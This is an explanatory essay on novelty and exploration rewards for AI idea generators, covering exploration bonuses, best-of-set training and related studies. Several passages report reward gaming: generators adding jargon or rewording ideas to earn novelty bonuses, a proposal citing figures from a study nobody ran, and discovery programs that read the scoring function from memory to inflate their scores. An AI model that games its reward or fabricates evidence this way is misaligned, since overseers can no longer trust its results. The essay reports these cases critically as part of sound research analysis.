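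A payment for being different works otherwise. Suppose that every infection study earned a fixed 0.3 for being unlike the rest of ulcer research. Its score would be 0.80 against 0.70 for acid reducers, and it would stay there after 4 tests or 4,000. The funder would never go back to acid reducers, even with overwhelming evidence that they paid better. A standing payment of this kind permanently changes which ideas are best to propose, so it makes sense only if difference is worth something in itself. (A reward for belief change does fade, since a settled question no longer surprises anyone.)

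Most bonuses for idea generators are closer to the standing payment, partly because the upper-confidence rule needs a count of how often someone has tried an option, and a generator rarely proposes exactly the same idea twice.

In mathematics, it is easy to count how often a model has given each answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the upper-confidence rule to a language model's final answers, giving a bonus to rare answers regardless of the reasoning that led to them. This raised the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, for every *k* tested. The paper also distinguishes *historical* exploration, which favours answers that have been rare over the whole of training, from *batch* exploration, which favours variety among answers sampled together. Both rely on a manageable number of possible answers and a way to check them, which are missing when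 a model proposes hypotheses about ulcers.

### Distance inside the model

A developer who has no list of possible answers can still measure how far apart ideas are. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. An output earns a large bonus if its representation points in a direction that earlier outputs have hardly covered.

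In a simplified case, any two lists point either the same way or at right angles. The bonus is then 1 ÷ (λ + n), where λ is a constant and *n* is the number of outputs pointing the same way as the one being scored, including that one. If λ = 1 and seven of eight outputs point the same way, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2. The formula works much like counting tries, but nobody has to decide which ideas belong together.

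Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, added this bonus when training a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. A frozen copy of the original model compared each story with seven others written for the same prompt, and the main reward was the share of these comparisons that the story won. They rescaled the bonus within each group of eight stories to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied it by 0.1.

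In the example with one odd story, that story gets about +0.26 after rescaling and the others get about −0.04 each. This gap of 0.30 is worth as much as winning two more of the seven comparisons. It would be just as large if the odd story differed only slightly from the rest, because rescaling stretches small differences to fill the range. Stories are also compared only within their own group, so a kind of story that appears once in every group counts as rare each time, and its bonus doesn't fade over time.

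Adding the bonus mostly made the stories worse. On one benchmark, the trained model's win rate against the original model fell from 73.9% to 60.0%. On a second, its Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) fell from 1577 to 1395. On a third, its score rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2. Motwani and colleagues write that their bonuses sometimes give strong gains, especially when they add a second one for stories that help the model predict its other stories. But with both bonuses, the win rate on the first benchmark was 66.0%, below the 73.9% with neither.

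The bonus may have had little to add because the main method already preserved most of the randomness in the model's writing. Fiction also differs greatly from science, and the judges were language models. But the experiment shows that rewarding distance can reduce quality, even when the bonus has a seemingly small weight.

### Distance from the literature

A developer can also compare an idea with published papers. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to propose research ideas less similar to existing work. For each question, the system searched online for four related papers. It compared texts by meaning, much as Tang and Yang did, and averaged each idea's similarity to the four papers. An idea earned one point if this average was below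 0.5 and zero otherwise, plus a point for correct formatting. The team used GRPO to train the model on these rewards, with eight ideas per question.

The average novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06. Because the training rewarded novelty, this rise shows that the model learned to earn its reward. Nobody tested the ideas, so we don't know whether they got better.

For example, when the task was to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA, the model's proposal before training combined two existing components, a map of which parts touch and a standard energy function. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating confidence. The team considers the later proposal more specific and more inventive. It may be, but more technical vocabulary would also move a text away from the retrieved papers, and the reward doesn't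 distinguish that from a more inventive idea.

With an all-or-nothing threshold, an idea just past it earns as much as a bizarre one, so the generator gains nothing by making its ideas ever stranger. Once all eight ideas pass, the threshold gives GRPO no further training signal. But it doesn't penalize repetition. Eight versions of one unusual idea would all pass, and so would the same unusual template applied to every question. Agent Laboratory produced unusual but very similar ideas even without training.

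The team warns that optimising novelty alone "risks ungrounded or implausible ideas" and recommends adding rewards for rigour or feasibility. Feasibility seems to be the more urgent problem on their own benchmark, where the best model they evaluated scored only 22.9 out of 100 for it.

### A novelty term in choosing the next hypothesis

The most useful evidence comes from ExperiGen, a system that tested its hypotheses, described in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026). One language-model agent proposes hypotheses about a dataset and another tests them statistically. In a dataset of online debates, for example, the system found that people who were among the first to reply to a post were about twice as likely to change its author's mind (19.9% against 9.5%).

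Each round starts with a new hypothesis, which should score highly on

plausibility + novelty compared with the hypotheses already confirmed.

The proposing agent sees the list of confirmed hypotheses and is prompted to look for something both plausible and different. Neither term is calculated, and the model's parameters never change. Once the agent has a starting hypothesis, it is told to stay close to it instead and refine it in response to the test results, for up to four steps in the comparison below. A hypothesis joins the list only if it passes a significance threshold made stricter to allow for the repeated attempts.

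Sengupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system. They counted the significant hypotheses it found and measured how accurately those hypotheses predicted outcomes in data from a different source.

| Version | News headlines: hypotheses | News headlines: accuracy | Fake reviews: hypotheses | Fake reviews: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18 | 65.2% | 16 | 85.1% |
| No instruction to be novel | 10 | 62.1% | 9 | 79.6% |
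| No list of confirmed hypotheses | 11 | 61.5% | 10 | 78.2% |
| No list and no refinement | 7 | 58.3% | 6 | 72.4% |

Without the novelty instruction, the system found 40 to 45% fewer significant hypotheses. It kept proposing small variations on the two or three most obvious patterns in the data. The counts were small and could easily shift by a few between runs, but the drop was almost the same on both datasets.

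In the third row, an agent that saw its past successes but was not told to depart from them found slightly fewer hypotheses than an agent that saw no successes. A record of past successes seems to help a search find more hypotheses only when something also pushes the search away from them.

This novelty term falls for ideas similar to confirmed hypotheses, but not for ideas similar to rejected ones, because rejected hypotheses never join the list. At the start of a round, the system therefore treats a line of inquiry that has failed ten times as if nobody had tried it. The upper-confidence rule would count those ten failures and lower the bonus. An easy improvement would be to add rejected hypotheses to the list, with a note of how thoroughly the system had tested each one.

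The comparison also says little about boldness, because it counts significant hypotheses without regard to their importance.

### Breaking habits early in training

A model learns only from what it tries, and an untrained model mostly tries the usual things. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, addressed this by changing what the model does rather than the reward it receives. "Night science" refers to the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses.

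The agent receives the title of a research grant and takes up to five steps to write a proposal. It can search the literature, stage a debate between imagined experts, challenge an assumption, write, or stop. The first three come in five levels of creativity. A level-1 search uses terms from the title, while a level-5 search looks in distant fields. During training, the system sometimes replaces the agent's chosen step with a randomly sampled one. The chance of this starts at 50% and declines, so the agent tries unfamiliar steps early and can keep using those that lead to high-scoring proposals.

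The swaps earn no reward, so there is nothing in them to game. However, the generator could game the reward for finished proposals. GPT-4.1 scores each one on distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance, with equal weight, so a third of the reward is always for being different.

Kargupta and colleagues tested several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared each of its proposals with a reference proposal that another model had reconstructed from the funded project. One judge predicted which of the two would be cited more, and another decided which was more original. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how many of seven kinds of research approach the proposals effectively covered.

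| Model | Wins on predicted citations | Wins on originality | Kinds of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.2 |
| Trained, creativity set only by random sampling | 11.5% | 19.8% | 5.5 |
| Trained, same steps without creativity levels | 24.9% | 46.6% | 6.2 |
| Night Science | 29.9% | 56.3% | 6.6 |
| Night Science, intermediate steps also rewarded | 26.2% | 61.6% | 6.0 |

Extra randomness in the choice of words did far less than instructions describing *how* to depart from routine. This suggests that raising a model's sampling temperature is a less effective way to broaden its ideas than giving it such instructions.

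The swaps' contribution is much less clear. Kargupta and colleagues write that removing the swaps reduced coverage by about 0.7 kinds of approach. But their results list the run without swaps as a variant of the version that also rewards intermediate steps. That version covered 6.0 kinds, and removing the swaps from it lowered the count by less than 0.1, well within the margin of error. If the listing is right, the 0.7 figure combines the effect of the swaps with the effect of a different reward.

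The last row of the table shows the results of adding an explicit exploration bonus. Half of the extra reward for intermediate steps depended on whether each step opened a direction that the earlier steps had not. Individual proposals became more original, though the margins of error overlap, but the set of proposals clearly became less varied. The model trained this way more often chose to challenge an assumption, so a bonus for novelty within each piece of work can evidently teach a model to favour one way of being novel.

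All of these scores are judgments of how promising the proposals looked, and nobody carried any of them out. The originality judge agreed with human experts only 72% of the time.

### How a generator can earn a bonus without a better idea

The easiest way to make an idea look new is to reword an old one. Si and colleagues' penalty for repeated wording could be avoided this way, and it gave no marked gain. Comparing meanings instead of words makes this harder, but a generator trained against any fixed measure of distance will find ways to raise its score without making the idea newer, such as adding jargon or an irrelevant detail from another field.

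Rewording old ideas can also defeat a bonus that fades with testing. If the funder in 1982 had counted each drug as a separate line of research, every new acid reducer would have started with no tests and the largest possible bonus. The funder would have paid for a long series of nearly identical trials in the name of exploration. Whoever groups ideas into lines should therefore group them by proposed mechanism, and the generator should have no say in it.

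Other ideas really are different but have no value. "Ulcers follow the phases of the moon" was further from the ulcer literature of 1982 than the infection hypothesis, so a bonus for distance would have rewarded it more. Test results should correct this, but slowly, because a bold idea that fails earns the same as a worthless one, just the bonus. If each bold idea has a 1 in 20 chance of success, a batch of 13 has about an even chance of containing no successes, and its rewards are then the same as those for 13 worthless ideas. Every batch therefore trains the generator to propose strange ideas, but only about half of the batches help it learn which strange ideas are good.

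Kargupta and colleagues give a milder example. When asked to improve online lectures, the version with rewarded intermediate steps proposed virtual teachers who make deliberate mistakes for students to catch. The idea is distinctive and may well be good, but the proposal supported it with precise figures for improved memory from a study nobody had done.

A bonus can also keep the ideas varied without improving the best one, and measures of variety can't detect this failure. The added ideas may all be mediocre, or they may take up tests that would have improved a promising idea.

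### What a fair comparison would measure

An exploration bonus should be judged by whether it improves the best confirmed result. Two copies of the same generator, one with the bonus and one without, would get the same testing budget and facilities. The bonus would not count toward the final score.

*Confirmed* means that the researchers test the leading ideas again on new data. If 100 changes have no real effect, noise alone will make the best of them look about 2.5 standard deviations better than no change. A bonus that favors ideas with noisier results would make the winner look more impressive without any real progress. The researchers would also have to repeat the whole comparison several times, because the best result of a single run depends heavily on luck.

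Generators with and without the bonus should be compared at equal compute, because unusual ideas tend to crash more often and take longer to run. If testing them takes twice as much compute, the generator without the bonus should get twice as many attempts. It should also get a simple duplicate filter, which requires no bonus and accounted for about half the gain in Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 search.

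ExperiGen is the closest to such a test, since it checked its hypotheses against data both with and without the novelty instruction. Its most striking result came from a separate trial with a large consumer brand. The system started from the modest observation that sign-up forms at the bottom of a web page do badly, and refined it into a claim about centred forms with a soft shadow. The company showed the new design to a random half of its visitors, who produced about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 from the other half. Sengupta and colleagues did not run a similar trial for the version without the novelty instruction, and the agent reached this design through the steps in which it stayed close to an idea it already had.

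## Rewarding a set of ideas by its best members

Rewards for surprise and exploration bonuses still score ideas one at a time. A *portfolio-level reward* scores a set of ideas together, for instance by its best result. Such a reward suits someone who will test ten ideas and use only the one that works best.

Ten independent safe ideas from the earlier comparison (an 80% chance of earning 1) almost always include a success, so their best result averages about 1. Ten independent bold ideas (a 5% chance of earning 20) include a success 40% of the time, so their best result averages

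20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8.0.

Bold ideas lead safe ones by only 1.0 to 0.8 when each idea is scored alone, but by eight to one when a set of ten is scored by its best idea.

This holds only if the ten ideas are really different. Ten versions of the infection hypothesis would all succeed or all fail, so their best result would average 20 × 0.05 = 1, no better than ten safe ideas. A best-of-set reward therefore favours distinct ideas as well as risky ones.

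This measure can also favour too much risk. Ten bold ideas score higher than ten safe ones whenever a bold success is worth more than about 2.5. At that value, a bold idea is worth 0.125 on average, less than a sixth of the average for a safe idea.

Scoring a set by its best idea also doesn't stop a confirmation reward from favoring safe ideas. If every success earns a reward of 1, the best of ten safe ideas still scores about 1 on average, while the best of ten bold ideas scores only 0.4. Scoring by the best idea can help bold ideas only if the reward also reflects how valuable each success is.

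### What one idea adds to a set

If every idea in a set received the set's score, a worthless idea would earn as much as the breakthrough next to it. A more precise method credits each idea with its marginal contribution:

credit = best result with the idea − best result without it.

Suppose a set contains one bold idea that succeeds and nine safe ideas, most of which also succeed. The bold idea earns 20 − 1 = 19, because removing it would lower the best result from 20 to 1. The safe ideas earn nothing, because removing any one of them leaves the best result unchanged. If the set contained two copies of the bold idea, neither would earn anything, because removing one would leave the other.

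*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) uses this credit to train a model for the best of K outputs. Each output is weighted by how much it is expected to improve on the best of K − 1 others. If a generator proposes a bold idea one time in ten and K is ten, the weight is about 0.91 for a bold idea and less than 0.00001 for a safe one.

These weights are never negative, which makes training noisy. Takashiro and colleagues correct this by comparing sets of equal size. An idea's score is the average best result of the sets that contain it, minus the average best result of the sets that don't. The table shows this score for two invented batches of four ideas, using sets of two. The ordinary score is an idea's reward minus the average reward of the other three.

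| Batch | Idea | Ordinary score | Best-of-two score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 20, 1, 1, 0 | Bold success | +19.3 | +19.0 |
| | Each safe success | −6.0 | −6.3 |
| | Failure | −7.3 | −6.3 |
| Rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 | Each safe success | +0.3 | 0 |
| | Failure | −1.0 | 0 |

The batch without a breakthrough shows the main benefit of best-of-two scoring. Ordinary training would penalise a failed bold idea in that batch, but best-of-two scoring would not, because every possible pair contains a success.

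### More problems solved, fewer at the first attempt

Most experiments with this kind of training use mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and the model gets several attempts. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained two language models either for success on a single attempt or for the best of eight attempts. The table shows the share of problems the models solved.

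| Model and training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, single attempt | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2, best of eight | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1, single attempt | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1, best of eight | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Training for the best of eight attempts slightly lowered both models' scores on the first attempt and raised their scores over sixteen attempts by five to six points. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing the number of attempts during training can improve both scores.

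Their toy example shows where the extra risk comes from. A generator aims at a point on a line, with random scatter. The reward rises up to the point 1 and drops to zero beyond it. A generator with one attempt should aim well short of the edge, but one with many attempts should aim closer, because several can land past the edge as long as one lands just inside.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the new training signal is the ordinary one multiplied by the chance that all the other attempts fail. With ten attempts, that chance is 0.63 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time, and about one in two million for a problem it solves 80% of the time. Training therefore shifts from easy problems to hard ones. This helps when people set the problems, but a generator that chooses its own hypotheses would still get more reward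 from a probable one.

Takashiro and colleagues tested their corrected scores on math problems against the uncorrected scores that Walder and Karkhanis had used. The corrected scores raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another.

### Learning from the top of the batch

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a small neural network to find the formula behind a set of data points. In each round, the network generated a batch of formulas and a program scored how well each fitted the data. Their *risk-seeking policy gradient* then trained the network only on the top few percent of formulas, weighting each one by how far its score exceeded the cutoff.

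In the two-idea example, a typical batch without a breakthrough would have a cutoff of 1. Safe successes would only equal the cutoff, and failures would fall outside the top group, so neither kind of idea would become more or less probable. A bold success would exceed the cutoff by 19.

Petersen and colleagues ran each version 100 times on each of 12 benchmark formulas. The risk-seeking version recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the same network trained on average reward. For the formula √x, the rates were 96% and 5%. On that formula, average-reward training achieved a better average but a worse best result, and its top formulas stopped improving early. Si and colleagues also found that their idea generator's best result stayed flat.

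*Learning to Discover at Test Time* applied a smoother version to language models. Each output gets a weight proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours the highest rewards. At β = 0.2, an output with a reward of 20 gets about 45 times the weight of one with a reward of 1. Raising β from near zero to a very large value shifts training from the average reward to the maximum. The method adjusts β during training because no fixed value worked well across tasks.

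The model trains on a single problem and can build on its earlier solutions. Which solution it builds on depends partly on the best result that solution has led to, rather than the average. One test separated the effects of these design choices on the task of speeding up a GPU routine used in predicting protein structures. The best human program for this task took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Best time, building on earlier solutions | Best time, starting afresh |
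|---|---|---|
| Weighted toward the best | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

When the model could build on earlier solutions, average-reward training was only 4% faster than no training, while weighting the best results cut the time by 42%. This is the clearest evidence that the objective matters for the best result, although it comes from one task. Without earlier solutions, the objective made almost no difference.

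Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Evolving in Thought Space*. They train only a small model that proposes changes in plain language, while a larger model with fixed parameters writes the programs. Their best solutions beat earlier published ones on all four tasks. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, the score rose from 89.4 to 91.9, compared with 89.1 for the best human program. The running time of the GPU routine fell only slightly, from 1,131 to 1,129 microseconds.

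The stronger program-writing model explains only part of this. When Jiang and colleagues used an older model for the packing puzzle, they scored 83.2, about the same as the 83.7 from training that older model directly, though at less than half the cost. But two other search methods that used the newer model scored only 78.4 and 83.8.

### Why the ideas can still narrow

Training on the top results doesn't guarantee variety. Top-of-batch and exponential methods score each idea by its own reward, so if ten copies of a breakthrough appear in a batch, training reinforces all ten. Marginal credit stops rewarding copies much sooner, but even it doesn't discourage them once the answer is known. On a fixed problem with a fixed score, a generator that always repeats the best solution gets the highest possible best-of-set reward. Walder and Karkhanis cite earlier work in which a best-of-set objective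 led to varied behaviour when the rewards were uncertain.

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured this narrowing on four mathematical problems. They grouped correct solutions by type of algorithm. After six rounds of training weighted toward the best solutions, a single group made up 82% to 93% of the correct ones.

To counter this, Riaz and colleagues trained five versions of the model's adjustable parameters side by side, kept them different from each other, and gave extra reward where they disagreed. At least three families remained on every problem. The best result improved on three of the four problems, but by less than half a percent each time, and they ran each comparison only once.

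Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, likewise warn that favouring top scores too strongly can suppress a direction that scores poorly now but would lead to better results after more work. They added a bonus for unusual word choices that led to internal states in the model that a small predictor did not predict. With this bonus, the best result, averaged over three runs, improved by up to 18.3% on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known value on the sixth.

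Both methods add a bonus to each output. A developer can instead build variety into the score of the set. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use

set score = average reward × (number of distinct strategies ÷ size of the set),

where another language model decides which answers share a strategy. An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

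Under this rule, a failure can receive more credit than a success. Suppose seven of eight answers succeed with the same strategy and the eighth fails with a different one. A set of four successes scores 1 × ¼ = 0.25, while a set of three successes and the failure scores ¾ × ½ = 0.375. The failed answer therefore receives a credit of about +0.06, and each success about −0.01.

This seems to work in mathematics. Ordinary GRPO reduced the number of distinct strategies among correct answers, and GRPO with a bonus for each unusual answer kept it roughly level. Poly-EPO raised that number steadily and solved up to 20% more test problems when given many attempts. With 32 or more attempts, the untrained model began to beat both versions of GRPO.

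For scientific hypotheses, the same rule can reward nonsense. "Ulcers follow the phases of the moon" would also earn +0.06 if it appeared beside seven confirmed drug comparisons. Multiplying by the average reward ensures that a set of pure nonsense scores zero, but a few strange ideas can still earn a reward if the others in the set are confirmed.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also rewards quality and difference in meaning together. Its models did better than models trained on quality alone, both on a single attempt and over many. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model write several distinct answers in one response and rewards it for how many are correct. An idea generator trained this way could consider its first nine ideas when writing the tenth, which it can't do when each idea is sampled separately.

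### What it costs to reward the best

With a best-of-set reward, the generator learns from few of its tests. It learns almost nothing from a batch without a bold success, and more than half of the batches in the earlier example of 128 ideas had none. Petersen and colleagues used two million tests per run, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* used about 25,600 per problem. Running that many tests is practical only when each one is as quick and easy as running a short computer program.

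Rewarding a set by its best member also rewards luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements usually exaggerates the true value, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose a generator proposes 100 changes to a program. Their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, and the best of 100 will typically measure about 5.6 points. Real differences account for only a fifth of the variance, so the winner's true effect is about 1.1 points.

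Training makes this worse, because a generator can learn to seek out noise. Compare two kinds of change:

- Each *reliable* change improves the program by 1 point, and its test has almost no error.
- Each *noisy* change does nothing, and its test has an error of 2 points.

The best of 100 reliable changes measures about 1, while the best of 100 noisy changes measures about 5. Rewarding the best member of a set would therefore train the generator to propose noisy changes, even though they are useless, whereas rewarding the set's average would not.

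The remedy is to test the winner again and base the reward only on the second result. Error in the new test is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the noisy winner now receives 0 on average and the reliable one receives 1. This adds one test per hundred. Rewarding the average of both tests isn't enough, since the noisy winner would still receive about 2.5. Retesting ten finalists and rewarding the highest second score would bring back a smaller version of the same error.

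Researchers retested the winning programs from some of the discovery systems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* timed its best programs for another GPU routine ten times on each of three machines. A different program was fastest on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human entry. Jiang and colleagues tested their fastest statistical programs on 15 new cases. The programs passed all 15, while an earlier system's program passed 13.

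Retesting doesn't catch a program that exploits the scoring function, because the exploit will work again. In a cloud-scheduling task in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), legitimate programs reached a score of about 0.01. Programs that scored above 0.015 typically found the scoring function in memory and used it to choose their answers, and the researchers had to discard them. A few such programs distort an average only a little, but a single one can determine the whole reward when a set is scored by its best member.

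### Projects that divide reviewers

Human funders also have to choose between scoring projects one by one and considering the whole set. NIH averages reviewers' scores, which gives no weight to how much the reviewers disagree. If disagreement suggests that a project could turn out very well or very badly, a funder who wants a few great successes should give it some weight.

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader tested whether scientists would do so. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants, and each ranked four sets of four projects for funding. The project descriptions came from real grants, but the experimenters invented the 30 reviewer scores shown with each one so that the average score and the amount of disagreement varied independently.

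The researchers gave the most weight to a project's average score. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a base of 33%. Raising the variance of the scores by one standard deviation added 1.8 points. This small preference for disagreement was stronger among researchers whose work was close to the project and almost absent among those whose work was far from it.

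The amount of money available also affected the choice. Another 250 researchers each picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project that had drawn more disagreement than those they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, they did not favour divisive ones.

Applying the preferences of the researchers closest to each project to four sets of review scores would change about one in ten funding decisions. The experimenters had assigned the scores at random, so disagreement carried no information about the projects, and the study can't show that divisive projects turn out better. About 9% of the scientists contacted took part, and none of them faced the consequences of a failed project. The study measured what scientists say they would fund, which may differ from what they would fund with a real budget.

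### How much of the work should be bold

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked a similar question about whole research communities in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If everyone works on the most promising approach, the last few people to join add little and would be more useful on a less promising one.

Suppose ten teams in 1982 want a lasting cure for ulcers. If *n* teams work on better acid reducers, that approach has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of providing the cure. If *n* teams research infection, the chance is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). These numbers are invented, and the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

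| Teams on acid reducers | Teams on infection | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 66% |
| 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 66% |

The best division puts four teams on the approach that is only a third as promising. If every team wanted to back the likeliest approach, they would all choose acid reducers. Kitcher argued that, surprisingly, teams that want credit can divide themselves better than this. If the teams on a successful approach share the credit equally, some will leave the crowded approach for the other one. In this example, they settle at eight teams on acid reducers and two on the alternative.

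Michael Strevens took the argument further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens defends this rule by arguing that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. For a similar reason, marginal credit gives no reward for a duplicate.

Neither argument gives a fixed share for bold work, because the answer depends on the payoffs and on how quickly extra effort stops helping. With the original payoff of 20, making all ten ideas bold gives the highest expected best result, 8.0, but leaves a 60% chance that nothing works. Replacing one bold idea with a safe one lowers the expected best result only to 7.9 and cuts the chance of total failure to 13%. If a bold success paid only 2.5, the best mix would be eight bold ideas and two safe ones.

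This all assumes that only the best result counts, which is reasonable when the ideas are competing ways to reach one goal, such as the fastest version of a program, but not when their benefits add up, as they do when ten modest treatments each help different patients. Suppose a bold success is worth 10. Ten safe ideas then produce an average total of 8, and ten bold ones an average total of 5. The best result, however, averages 4 in the bold set and 1 in the safe set. Rewarding only the best result would therefore favor the bold set, even though its total benefit is more than a third lower.

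Incremental work also makes larger successes possible. Marshall and Warren relied on endoscopes, stains and culture methods that others had gradually improved. The record-breaking GPU program came from improving earlier solutions.
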